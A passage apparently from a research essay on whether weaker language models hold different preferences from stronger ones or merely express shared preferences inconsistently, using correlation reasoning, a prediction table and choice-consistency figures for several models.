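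Wang and colleagues found that on jobs, weaker models tended to agree more with other weak models than with strong ones. This counts against the idea that weak models have the same preferences as strong ones and merely express them badly. Suppose every model shares one ranking of jobs, and random errors reduce a weak model's correlation with that ranking to 0.6 and a strong model's to 0.9. Two weak models would then have a correlation of 0.36 with each other (0.6 × 0.6), while a weak and a strong model would have a correlation of 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9), so weak models would agree more with strong models than with one another. Since the result was the opposite, weak models seem to have something in common beyond random error. They could share a different set of preferences, or a shortcut such as picking whichever description looks easier.

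The two readings make different predictions about models that nobody has tested yet and about weak models in easier conditions.

| | If preferences themselves grow | If only the ability to act on them grows |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Preferences keep getting stronger even after errors on alphabetical comparisons have almost disappeared | Strength and consistency level off once such errors are rare |
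| Weak models with short descriptions, shown in both orders | Choices remain inconsistent or indifferent | Choices become nearly as consistent as those of strong models, with a similar ranking |
| Weak models in free time with repaired tools | Sessions remain short | Sessions become longer and the activities more like those of strong models |

Zhou and Ackerman's data offer a hint about the second row. Their outcomes were short and easy to read, and the estimates for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, predicted 93.6% of its choices, compared with 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. A small model can evidently be consistent when the comparison is simple. But many of these choices involved numbers of lives saved, where a model can be consistent just by preferring the larger number. The same model might still struggle to choose between two job descriptions.
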